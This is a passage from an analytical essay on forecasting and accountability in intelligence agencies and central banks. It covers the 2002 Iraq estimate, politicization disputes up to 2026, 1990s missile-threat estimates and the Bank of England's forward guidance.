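The best-fitting value, *a* = 2.2, changes a forecast of 75% to about 92%. It reduced the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. However, the researchers chose the value using the same forecasts they corrected, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

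Analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional norm of caution. It may also be an example of inductive risk, with analysts hedging more where a mistake would do more harm, although nobody had asked them to weigh the consequences. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found good discrimination and calibration, with some underconfidence.

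### Easy questions and rival forecasters

An analyst can score very well by predicting that governments will not do things they were never likely to do. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that many of the Canadian questions were of this kind. On more than half of the Canadian questions, the analysts had given a probability of 0 or 10% to something that did not happen, or 90 or 100% to something that did. Also, 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. Experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the outcomes were known, when surprises tend to look less surprising.

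Mandel and Barnes noted that people are usually overconfident on hard questions, whereas these analysts were most underconfident on them. This makes it less likely that easy questions explain the whole pattern, but it does not show how difficult the questions were. The analysts also wrote their own forecasts and could avoid events they had no idea how to predict. The study is good evidence that a well-run office can forecast regional politics a few months ahead, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same office could forecast a technology 15 years ahead.

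Intelligence agencies look worse when compared with outsiders, though not by as much as people often claim. Tetlock and Mellers led the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their best teams of volunteers got Brier scores close to the Canadians' over similar time frames, but on different questions. In Leech and Yagudin's fairer comparison, such amateurs had no statistically significant lead over US analysts. *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies was more accurate than written reports. However, readers had to infer the reports' probabilities from their wording, and Mandel replied that it was too soon to call the market better.

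Better data would settle some of this, but agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons: analysts rarely use numbers, agencies do not routinely record what happened, researchers only recently offered clear guidance on measurement, and some officials may fear what the results would show. The first two are easy to fix, as the Canadian division showed. Fear is harder to overcome, since one published error can do an agency more political damage than many correct forecasts can repair. Directive 203 requires agencies to review their products against standards that include accuracy, but it does not require them to keep a running count of correct and incorrect forecasts.

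Without such a count, agencies learn mainly from scandals. Tetlock and Mellers warn that when politicians berate analysts for missing a threat, the analysts learn only to raise more alarms, and then to raise fewer after one proves false.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, Congress was about to debate war against Iraq, but no estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes existed. Several Democratic senators asked for one. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, intelligence agencies finished it in three weeks, though such estimates normally take months. Congress authorised the war ten days after the estimate was finished.

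Most of the estimate concerned what Iraq already had and was hiding, though the agencies also forecast when it would have a nuclear weapon. After the invasion, a US team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush appointed, compares the estimate with the team's findings.

| | What most agencies judged | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
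|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to rebuild the capability after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile production facilities | No stockpiles and no mobile facilities |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of renewed production |

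The nuclear judgement rested largely on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium, though they had the same dimensions and material as tubes Iraq used in ordinary rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. The biological judgement depended on an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his reports. Some officials had serious doubts about Curveball before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them as he prepared to present the case to the United Nations.

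The commission blamed analysts for becoming so convinced that Iraq had weapons that they demanded proof it had none, and for not telling policymakers how weak the evidence was. It considered their original suspicion reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors.

Some agencies objected, and they were right. In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the aluminium tubes were probably not meant for them. The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq's new drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents. But most readers would not have weighed a footnote from experts against the view of "most agencies".

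The public could not weigh the classified estimate. The CIA published an unclassified paper the same month, but the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that Senate investigators found that the paper left out important dissents and overstated what the agencies knew. According to an article on Global Policy Forum, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents became "Baghdad has begun renewed production", and an admission that the agencies had little specific information about the stockpile was removed. The White House released excerpts from the classified text only in July 2003, after the invasion, according to the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

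Even the classified version stated flatly in its opening paragraph that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and the agencies gave that judgement high confidence. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that "we assess" would have been more accurate there too. Several analysts blamed the rush, but the committee concluded that more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies.

The commission found no evidence that the White House pushed the agencies into their conclusions, and analysts told it unanimously that pressure had not changed their judgements. The Senate committee's 2004 report also found no evidence of pressure (PBS, 2004). The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, is more suspicious. It points out that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate that the paper supposedly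 summarised. This suggests that officials wanted a public case for war before they had a coordinated judgement, though it does not prove that anyone altered the judgement.

Officials also claimed more about Iraq than the agencies did. A 2008 Senate report found that intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims (Arms Control Today, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan (Los Angeles Times, *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*).

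Congress responded to Iraq and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by creating the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 and moving the council into the director's office. Agency heads must now assess in writing the credibility of the sources behind an estimate's main judgements. Estimates include explanations of their terms and more space for disagreement. These procedures improved the sourcing, but they could not settle which true statement should come first. A 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took 17 months and ran to about 140 pages. It too caused an uproar, because its published summary opened with the finding that Iran had halted work on weapons in 2003. Critics replied that uranium enrichment, which continued, was the harder part of making a bomb.

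### Politicization and the Venezuela assessment

Politicization means bending an expert conclusion to suit a policy already chosen. The Iraq inquiries looked mainly for direct pressure, but it can happen in other ways:

- Officials can tell analysts to change a conclusion.
- Officials can punish the authors of unwelcome conclusions, after which other analysts may censor themselves.
- Officials can publish the convenient parts of an assessment and drop the qualifications, as in the public paper on Iraq.
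- Officials can go around the agencies. Two Pentagon offices compiled their own intelligence on Iraq before the war.
- Analysts can slant their work against a policy they dislike. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said intelligence officers sometimes feel a strong impulse to show that a policy is wrong.

In March 2025, President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Outside a declared war, the act applies only to an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. Trump's proclamation said the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, but US intelligence agencies had concluded in February that it was not.

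After the press reported that conclusion, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, asked analysts to "rethink" it. They did, and in a memorandum dated 7 April the council again concluded that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI dissented in part, judging that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate.

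A freedom-of-information request made the memorandum public in early May. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies.

Asking analysts to reconsider an assessment can be proper, depending on the reason, and the analysts on Iraq would have benefited from such a request. The New York Times reported in May that Joe Kent had asked in an email for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president, which is a political reason. The administration's reason for dismissing the two leaders would be a good one if they had slanted the memorandum, but Gabbard's office published no evidence that they had. The timing of the dismissals does not prove retaliation, but analysts could still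 conclude that unwelcome findings might put their jobs at risk.

### The council up to December 2026

The council has since lost some of its ability to speak for all the agencies. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA, which has the most analysts, stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025 during a feud with Gabbard's office. One official told them that the CIA had begun to co-write some again in recent months, and a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully". But Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that in late November the CIA was still reluctant to lend staff to the council.

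Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Trump first named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known intelligence background, as acting director, and by October Jay Clayton held the post.

Observers disagree about how much the analysis itself has suffered. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that dismissals and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term* said some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House, but did not say on which subjects. Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) cites press reports that analysts warned Trump about the risks of war with Iran before it began in February 2026, and that later assessments contradicted his claims about the war. These accounts can all be true,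 since some analysts may stay quiet while others do not. Self-censorship leaves few traces, so outsiders can't tell how common it is.

### Who can hold the authors to account

Congress has the most power to hold the agencies accountable for national intelligence estimates. Its two intelligence committees receive the estimates, can question officials and control budgets. The Senate committee's 2004 report on Iraq shows what a determined inquiry can do, but it came after the war had started. The committees also depend on the agencies for information. Banco and Landay report that Gabbard's office, having accused lawmakers of leaks, briefly stopped sending them intelligence reports after US military action in Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Maduro in January 2026. Democrats will control both committees from January 2027, and Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve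 du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026) predicts that they will question the CIA's director about politicization.

Analysts can take complaints of bias or politicization to an internal ombudsman. Directive 203 lets the ombudsman hear complaints in confidence, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but not overturn a decision or reinstate anyone. The ombudsman also reports to one of the director's deputies, which is a weakness when the complaint is about the director's office. The post can still be useful for reporting bias on both sides of a political dispute. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate that political appointees had altered assessments of Russian election interference and that some analysts had held back on China because they disliked Trump's policies.

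Declassification lets the public judge estimates, but the president and the director of national intelligence decide what to release. In July 2025 Gabbard accused Obama administration officials of a "treasonous conspiracy" over a 2016 assessment of Russian interference. According to Just Security, a review ordered by the CIA's director did not support the charge. The freedom-of-information law is a better safeguard because outsiders can request a release, as happened with the Venezuela memorandum, though agencies can still withhold secrets. Publishing dissents whenever officials publish the main judgement would also help, and would have changed what Americans read about Iraq in 2002.

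### Distance or closeness

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, made the classic argument for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers. He accepted that analysts need policymakers' guidance, but warned that they lose their objectivity if they get too close. Gates argued in 1987 that irrelevance was the greater danger, because analysts who do not know what policymakers are trying to do answer questions that policymakers are not asking.

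Kent's office kept its distance from policymakers, yet in September 1962 it argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks this among the agencies' greatest blunders. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, but the ground war took days. A former Senate staff member complained that the committee never received information on US capabilities, such as the planned use of stealth aircraft. This supports Gates's view, because forecasting a war requires knowledge of both sides.

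Closeness to policymakers has its own drawbacks. When a senator remarked in September 2002 that the president had no estimate on Iraq, the CIA's director, George Tenet, answered that he saw the president six mornings a week. Unlike an estimate, those briefings had no footnotes recording dissent from agencies such as the Department of Energy. The commission that reviewed the intelligence on Iraq later found that the short articles in the president's daily brief left little room for doubt. At his 1991 confirmation hearing, Robert Gates denied charges from former colleagues that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet Union.

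The two positions conflict less if they apply to different stages. Policymakers should help choose the questions and tell analysts what they plan to do, then stay out while analysts decide on the answers. The CIA described roughly this arrangement in the 1980s, when it listed excluding policymakers from analysis and coordination among the safeguards for estimates. The arrangement would not have prevented the Iraq failure, which came mostly from bad sources and untested assumptions, and it does not protect analysts from a director who can dismiss them afterwards.

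It also assumes that the person who approves an estimate does not make the policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026 while remaining intelligence director. An estimate of China's progress in AI would now need approval from the official in charge of the policy it might contradict.

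## Missile threat forecasts and US missile defence

Forecasts of enemy missiles have shaped US weapons programmes since the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had no such force. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower.

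By then Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up work on missile submarines and to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The mistaken forecast was only one cause of the buildup, since President Eisenhower had started both programmes and Kennedy kept building after the gap had vanished. The agencies had largely estimated what the Soviet Union could build, but many people read these estimates as predictions of what it would build. People confused the two again in the 1990s debate over whether to build a missile defence.

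### What the 1995 estimate forecast

National Intelligence Estimate 95-19, the missile estimate that Clinton relied on in 1995, is best known for predicting that no new country would have a missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada in the next 15 years. The text that the CIA released in 2024 is less reassuring in places. North Korea was developing the Taepo Dong 2, a missile with an estimated range of 4,000 to 6,000 km. At the upper end of that range, it could hit parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. Some analysts thought it could be operational by 2000, others no earlier than 2005.

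The analysts also expected North Korea to have a longer-range missile, but only after 2010. It might have one with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km "as early as 2010" if its programme was more aggressive than seemed likely and went faster than they thought possible. They judged that Iran could not build an intercontinental missile in less than 15 years. India, Israel and Japan could each have built one in about five years, but probably would not want to.

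Clinton claimed more in his veto message than this text supported, because the agencies foresaw a possible threat to parts of two states within the coming decade.

Congress then dropped the deadline for deploying a defence, and Clinton (1996) signed the revised bill. The administration's own plan, known as "3+3", was to develop the technology for three years and then decide whether the threat justified deploying a system by 2003, according to a policy statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

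This plan depended on how much warning the country would get. John McLaughlin, who supervised estimates at the National Intelligence Council, later testified that the agencies were confident of detecting flight tests at least five years before a missile was deployed. With that much warning, the government could safely wait if a defence took three years to deploy. But anyone who expected less than three years' warning had a reason to build immediately, even if they agreed that an attack was unlikely.

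### Objections and reviews

Republicans who wanted a missile defence found the estimate a serious obstacle. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* predicted in 1996 that votes on the next missile defence bill would depend on whether members of Congress saw the threat as near or remote. At a hearing that December, Senator James Inhofe said opponents had repeatedly cited the estimate against him (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States*, 1996). Another senator had claimed that the White House "dramatically influenced" it.

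Davis and colleagues, auditors at Congress's General Accounting Office, judged the 1995 estimate of the missile threat against five standards, without assessing the threat themselves. They compiled the standards from the writings of intelligence officials and earlier commissions. A good estimate should give odds where feasible, state its assumptions, explore unlikely futures, include dissents and admit gaps in the evidence. The 1995 estimate met only the last two. The auditors thought its main judgement was too certain, given the caveats and gaps in the evidence that it noted. They also criticised it for presenting thinly supported assumptions as judgements. For example, the agencies used one paragraph to defend the claim that no country would sell an intercontinental missile.

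The agencies also failed to state the warhead weight they had assumed for the Taepo Dong 2. A lighter warhead lets the same missile fly further. The auditors cited another missile whose range would rise by 90% if its payload fell by 70%. McLaughlin told the senators that the agencies generally assumed a payload of 1,000 to 1,200 kg, because early nuclear warheads are heavy. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, replied that a 500 kg payload could carry a large amount of anthrax.

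Robert Gates, another former CIA director, led a second review required by Congress. The panel's declassified report, *NIE 95-19* (CIA, 1996), found no evidence of politicization but called the estimate "politically naive". Senior officials had not warned the analysts how controversial their work would be, and the analysts had rushed to finish it. The panel called the failure to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish from every possible perspective".

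It also found that the analysts treated motives inconsistently. They gave little attention to why a hostile country might want an intercontinental missile, because they thought no such country could build one in time. But they dismissed ship-launched cruise missiles, which such countries could build, because they saw no good reason for anyone to use them.

Even so, the Gates panel thought the main conclusion was right and that the evidence for it was stronger than the agencies had presented. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles. No country had developed a multistage long-range missile without flight tests, and test programmes almost always lasted years.

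At the hearing, Osias, who oversaw the estimate, gave a figure that the agencies had left out. They put each country's chance of deploying an intercontinental missile by 2010 below 5%, even before considering whether the country wanted one. This figure was useful, and it also shows why "no country will" was too strong. If three countries each had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The agencies' figure would have been lower than that but above zero, since 5% was an upper limit and some countries might not try.

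### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress ordered another assessment in September 1996, before the Gates panel reported. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated the nine members of the Rumsfeld Commission, which Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, chaired. In July 1998 the commission concluded unanimously in its *Executive Summary* (1998) that North Korea and Iran could each "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means. It said that Iraq would need ten years, and that the United States might not know about the decision for several years after any of these countries made it.

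The commission reached this conclusion by a different method from that of intelligence analysts, who usually projected a missile programme forward from what they knew about it. The commissioners worked backward from the first flight of a long-range missile, asking what a country still had to do to get there and whether it could buy or steal what it lacked while hiding the work. They also looked at inputs to a country's programme, such as foreign technology and new underground facilities, because these appear before any flight test.

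The commissioners defended going beyond the firm evidence by arguing that assessments based narrowly on known facts had run two to eight years behind the real programmes and had missed some programmes completely. North Korea was a good recent example. It had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile after what the commissioners believed was a single successful test, when US analysts had expected a series.

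The commission's conclusion and the 1995 estimate could both be true, although they seemed to contradict each other. The agencies had forecast whether a new country would have a missile able to reach the contiguous 48 states by 2010. The commissioners' projection covered all 50 states and applied only if a country decided to acquire such a missile. They also considered lighter versions of the Taepo Dong 2, which they thought could fly 10,000 km and reach Arizona or Wisconsin.

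General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted nearly all of the commission's main points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. On 31 August 1998, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. The missile was smaller than the one the commission feared most, but it was the kind of surprise the commission had warned about.

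In March 1999 the Senate passed the National Missile Defense Act by 97 votes to 3, and Clinton signed it in July. The act made it US policy to deploy a defence against limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible", subject to annual funding. It replaced the threat condition in Clinton's earlier plan with a technological one, so a forecast of a low threat would no longer be a formal reason to wait.

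The intelligence agencies also changed their approach in their 1999 estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, which took the commission's recommendations into account and drew on missile contractors' ideas of what hostile states might build. It projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face intercontinental missile threats from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited nationwide defences, and the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004.

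### How the forecasts turned out

North Korea first tested the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and the missile failed within about a minute. A related rocket put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. On 4 July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile, which analysts thought could reach Alaska. After a second test on 28 July, they thought it could reach much of the contiguous United States. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009 but had carried out no confirmed test of an intercontinental missile by the end of 2025.

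| Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile able to reach the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | First such test in 2017 | Right |
| 1995: Taepo Dong 2 operational in 2000 or 2005 at the earliest | First test failed in 2006 | Not contradicted, but early |
| 1995: Iran needs at least 15 years | No test by 2010 | Right |
| 1998: Iran may test its medium-range Shahab-3 at any time | Test on 21 July 1998, six days after the report's date | Right |
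| 1998: North Korea and Iran need about five years from a decision | North Korean test in 2017, no confirmed Iranian test | Depends on the date of the decision |
| 1999: Iran "probably" an intercontinental missile threat by 2015 | No test by 2015 | Wrong |

The 1995 estimate was more accurate about dates, but that doesn't justify its certainty. Even if the chance of a new missile had been 10%, one probably wouldn't have appeared. North Korea also suspended long-range tests in 1999 during talks with the United States and did not resume them until 2006. Alarm over its missiles may therefore have delayed them, although its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile came 11 years after that.

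The commission's five-year figure is harder to score because nobody outside North Korea and Iran knows when, or whether, their leaders made the decision. If no missile appears, a defender of the figure can say they had not yet decided. But the commissioners also wrote that both countries were "even now" pursuing the ability to threaten US territory directly. If that meant they had already decided, both should have had that ability by about 2003. Neither did, so either five years was far too short or the commission was wrong about what the two countries were trying to do.

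The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission’s Predictions* argues that the commission's report has "stood the test of time remarkably well". That is too generous about the report's timing but fair about its account of how countries develop missiles. The auditors had found that the 1995 estimate assumed, without saying so, that an intercontinental missile needed about five years of flight tests. In 2017 North Korea flew three in less than five months and then declared its nuclear force complete. A government that counted on five years' warning from the first test would have been badly mistaken.

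The 1999 estimate moved towards the commission's view, and its forecast for Iran was less accurate. On the scale that US analysts have used since 2015, "probable" means 55% to 80%. If "probably" meant the same in 1999, the Iran forecast would have a Brier score between 0.30 and 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

### Whether rival experts are a check

When Clinton vetoed the bill, the public could examine only the estimate's main judgement, which officials had declassified during the Senate debate. *Defending America*, by Lindsay and O'Hanlon, later reprinted parts of a secret summary written for the president. The Senate committee's staff investigated whether the White House had influenced the estimate, but the committee withheld their report until after the 1996 election. At the December hearing, vice chairman Bob Kerrey said some members still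 objected to publishing the report, and he suspected they disliked its finding that the estimate had not been politicized.

Competition between experts helped make the reasoning behind the forecasts public. The Gates panel's report made the agencies' technical case public, including parts the agencies had left out of their own estimate. The commission published its reasoning as well as its conclusions, though its full 307-page report was classified. By 1999 the agencies were publishing an unclassified version of their estimate.

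The commission also had more credibility than a panel of like-minded hawks would have had. Its members included the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing critic of national missile defence, and they said that they still disagreed about how to respond to missile threats. They did not recommend a response, since Congress had not asked for one.

Critics saw the commission as a way to get a more useful answer. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* claimed that Republicans demanded the commission because the 1995 estimate had weakened the case for missile defence. "Team B" was a group of outside experts who in 1976 reviewed estimates of Soviet forces. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence analyst, complained in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that the commission preferred unlikely worst cases to the considered views of professionals. Mitchell, in *Team B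 Intelligence Coups*, treats the commission as a precursor of the Pentagon offices that bypassed the intelligence agencies before the Iraq war.

The critics are right that politicians can exploit this kind of competition without pressuring any expert. Suppose an honest panel has a 30% chance of reaching an alarming conclusion. If Congress appoints three independent panels, the chance that at least one will be alarming is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If politicians keep ordering reviews until they get the answer they want, the last review is much weaker evidence than it seems. The commission only partly fits this pattern, because Congress created it after an estimate that many legislators disliked but before the Gates panel had reported.

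A temporary panel is also hard to hold to account. The commissioners could lose their reputations, but there was no permanent agency to reform or future forecasts to improve. Rumsfeld became defence secretary again in 2001 and oversaw the deployment of the interceptors.

Gates wanted the intelligence agencies to organise their own "red team", a group of outsiders who would look for threats that the analysts had missed. He told the senators that the 1976 exercise had set back the use of outside views by a decade because analysts resented having it imposed on them. Analysts would probably cooperate more with a red team organised by their own agencies, but the agencies could choose lenient critics. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring regular outside reviews, whatever the last estimate concluded, and by making analysts and reviewers answer the same question with probabilities.

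### Possible or likely

Such a rule would also have shown that the choice of question involved a value judgement. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Arlen Specter, suggested that Congress or the president might accept the 1995 forecast and still build a defence, because the consequences of being wrong were too serious. This is another case of inductive risk, and the rule for suspending a pesticide applies. If failing to build a needed defence would be 19 times as bad as building a useless one, the government should build it once the chance of needing it exceeds 5%, or 1% if failing to build it would be 99 times as bad.

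The commission's question favoured action because it did not require a threat to pass any stated threshold. A reader could not tell whether "within about five years of a decision" described an event with a 2% or a 40% chance. The agencies' approach also involved a value judgement. Osias explained that the head of the Pentagon's missile defence office had asked for the earliest dates that "could reasonably be expected", and that the agencies took this to mean dates with a 5% chance of being too late. A 1% cut-off would have produced earlier dates. No elected official chose the 5% figure, and the estimate did not disclose it.

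Building a defence too early risked harming arms control as well as wasting money. Clinton warned in his veto message that the bill would bring the United States into conflict with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and endanger two other treaties that would cut US and Russian strategic warheads by two-thirds from Cold War levels. A defence against a few North Korean missiles might therefore have left more Russian missiles in place. No one had asked the agencies or the commission to compare those dangers.

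## Central bank forecasts and forward guidance

In a central bank, the committee that forecasts inflation also sets the interest rate. Its members learn of their mistakes much sooner than analysts of missile threats do. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so a bad forecast usually becomes obvious within a year or two, while most of the people who made it are still in office.

### From mandate to rate decision

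In a 1998 law, Parliament required the Bank of England to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's policy on growth and employment (Bank of England, 2024). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, sets the inflation target, now 2%. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) vote on Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays commercial banks on their deposits with it.

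Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but did not define either, and the Fed chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. British politicians have specified the Bank of England's goal more fully, as Tucker's criteria for delegation require, and have said which aim comes first.

The committees need forecasts because interest rates affect inflation slowly. A change in rates has more effect over the following one or two years than in the next few months, so raising rates only once inflation is high would usually be too late. In calm periods, the committees can use the forecast simply, raising rates if inflation looks likely to be above target in the medium term and cutting them if it looks likely to be below.

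The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes how the Bank makes its forecast. Work starts about six weeks before a quarterly meeting. Staff draft a three-year forecast, using an economic model called COMPASS, other evidence and their own judgement. They revise it with members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who approve the final version. The Bank then publishes it in its *Monetary Policy Report*.

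The Bank of England's main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path investors expect, which may not be the path the MPC intends, so it is strictly a projection. It also gives investors indirect guidance, since projected inflation below the 2% target suggests that they expect rates to go too high. In November 2022 investors expected Bank Rate to peak at about 5.25%. The Bank projected that inflation would then fall far below target, and most of the MPC judged that, if the projection was right, Bank Rate would peak lower than investors expected. But high inflation lasted longer than the Bank had projected, and Bank Rate reached 5.25% in August 2023.

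### Forward guidance, fan charts and dots

Forward guidance means telling the public where interest rates are likely to go. Anna Paulson (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains in *Monetary Policy Communication* that this matters because the Fed controls an overnight rate, but families borrow for 30 years to buy a house and businesses borrow for five years to buy equipment. The interest they pay depends on the rates that investors expect over the life of the loan.

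For a two-year loan, the relationship is roughly

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂*ᵉ*)/2 + *premium*

where *R* is the two-year rate, *r*₁ this year's short-term rate, *r*₂*ᵉ* the short-term rate that investors expect next year, and the premium what lenders charge for tying up their money. Leave the premium aside and suppose that *r*₁ is 4%. If investors expect 4% next year too, the two-year rate is 4%. If the central bank persuades them to expect 3%, the two-year rate falls to 3.5% at once, although the bank has not changed its own rate.

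Forward guidance can be a forecast of interest rates, which economists call "Delphic" after the Greek oracle, or a promise about them, which they call "Odyssean" after Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast. Promises are most useful when rates are already near zero, because the central bank cannot cut much further but can credibly commit to keeping rates low for longer than it would later want to.

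In 1996 the Bank of England introduced fan charts, which show inflation as a line that spreads into shaded bands over the forecast period. The bands are darkest around the outcomes the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) considers most likely, and the MPC puts a 90% probability on inflation falling within them. If the charts are well calibrated, inflation should land outside the bands about one time in ten.

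The Fed's "dot plot" shows where each policymaker thinks the interest rate should be at the end of each of the next few years, with one anonymous dot per person. The Fed has published it four times a year since 2012. The Fed does not link each dot to that person's forecasts of inflation and unemployment, so readers cannot tell whether two policymakers disagree about the economy or about how to respond to it.

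### The 7% threshold

In August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor of the Bank of England, the MPC announced that it would not raise Bank Rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank did not expect it to reach 7% until 2016. The guidance would lapse earlier if:

- the MPC expected inflation of 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months' time
- the public's medium-term inflation expectations seemed to be drifting away from the target
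- the Bank's financial stability committee warned that low rates had become a serious danger.

Carney insisted that 7% unemployment was a threshold and not a trigger. When unemployment reached that level, the MPC would reconsider interest rates but might leave them unchanged.

Unemployment fell to 6.9% in the three months to February 2014, about two years before the Bank had expected. The economy had grown faster than the Bank forecast, and output per worker had hardly risen, so employers hired more people. But inflation had dropped below 2% and wages were rising slowly, so the Bank had little reason to raise rates.

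The MPC had already replaced the threshold that February with guidance based on spare capacity, the extra output the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. It estimated spare capacity at 1% to 1.5% of GDP and said it would aim to use this up over the following years. It also said that any rate increases would be gradual and that rates would probably settle well below the 5% that had been usual before the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody can measure spare capacity directly, so the new guidance was safer for the MPC but gave the public less to check.

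In June 2014 Carney hinted that rates might rise sooner than investors expected. Rates did not rise, and Pat McFadden, an MP on the Treasury Committee, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". Bank Rate stayed at 0.5% until August 2016, when the MPC cut it.

The Bank was therefore badly wrong about unemployment but roughly right that rates would stay low for about three years, which mattered most to borrowers. It mistakenly treated unemployment as a good guide to when rates should rise. The MPC's discretion kept this forecasting error from causing a bad decision. An automatic trigger would have raised rates in 2014, when inflation was already below target.

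### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. In July 2023 the Bank's board asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. He and his team interviewed about 60 people and small groups, and he sat in on the meetings where the MPC made its November 2023 decision. The auditors who reviewed the 1995 missile estimate had no comparable access.

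Bernanke compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks and of outside forecasters in Britain. The Bank's accuracy had worsened significantly, but so had theirs, to a comparable degree. He therefore attributed the decline mostly to shocks that hit everyone, such as the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The comparison shows that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have done better, because forecasters who use similar models and read each other's work tend to make the same mistakes.

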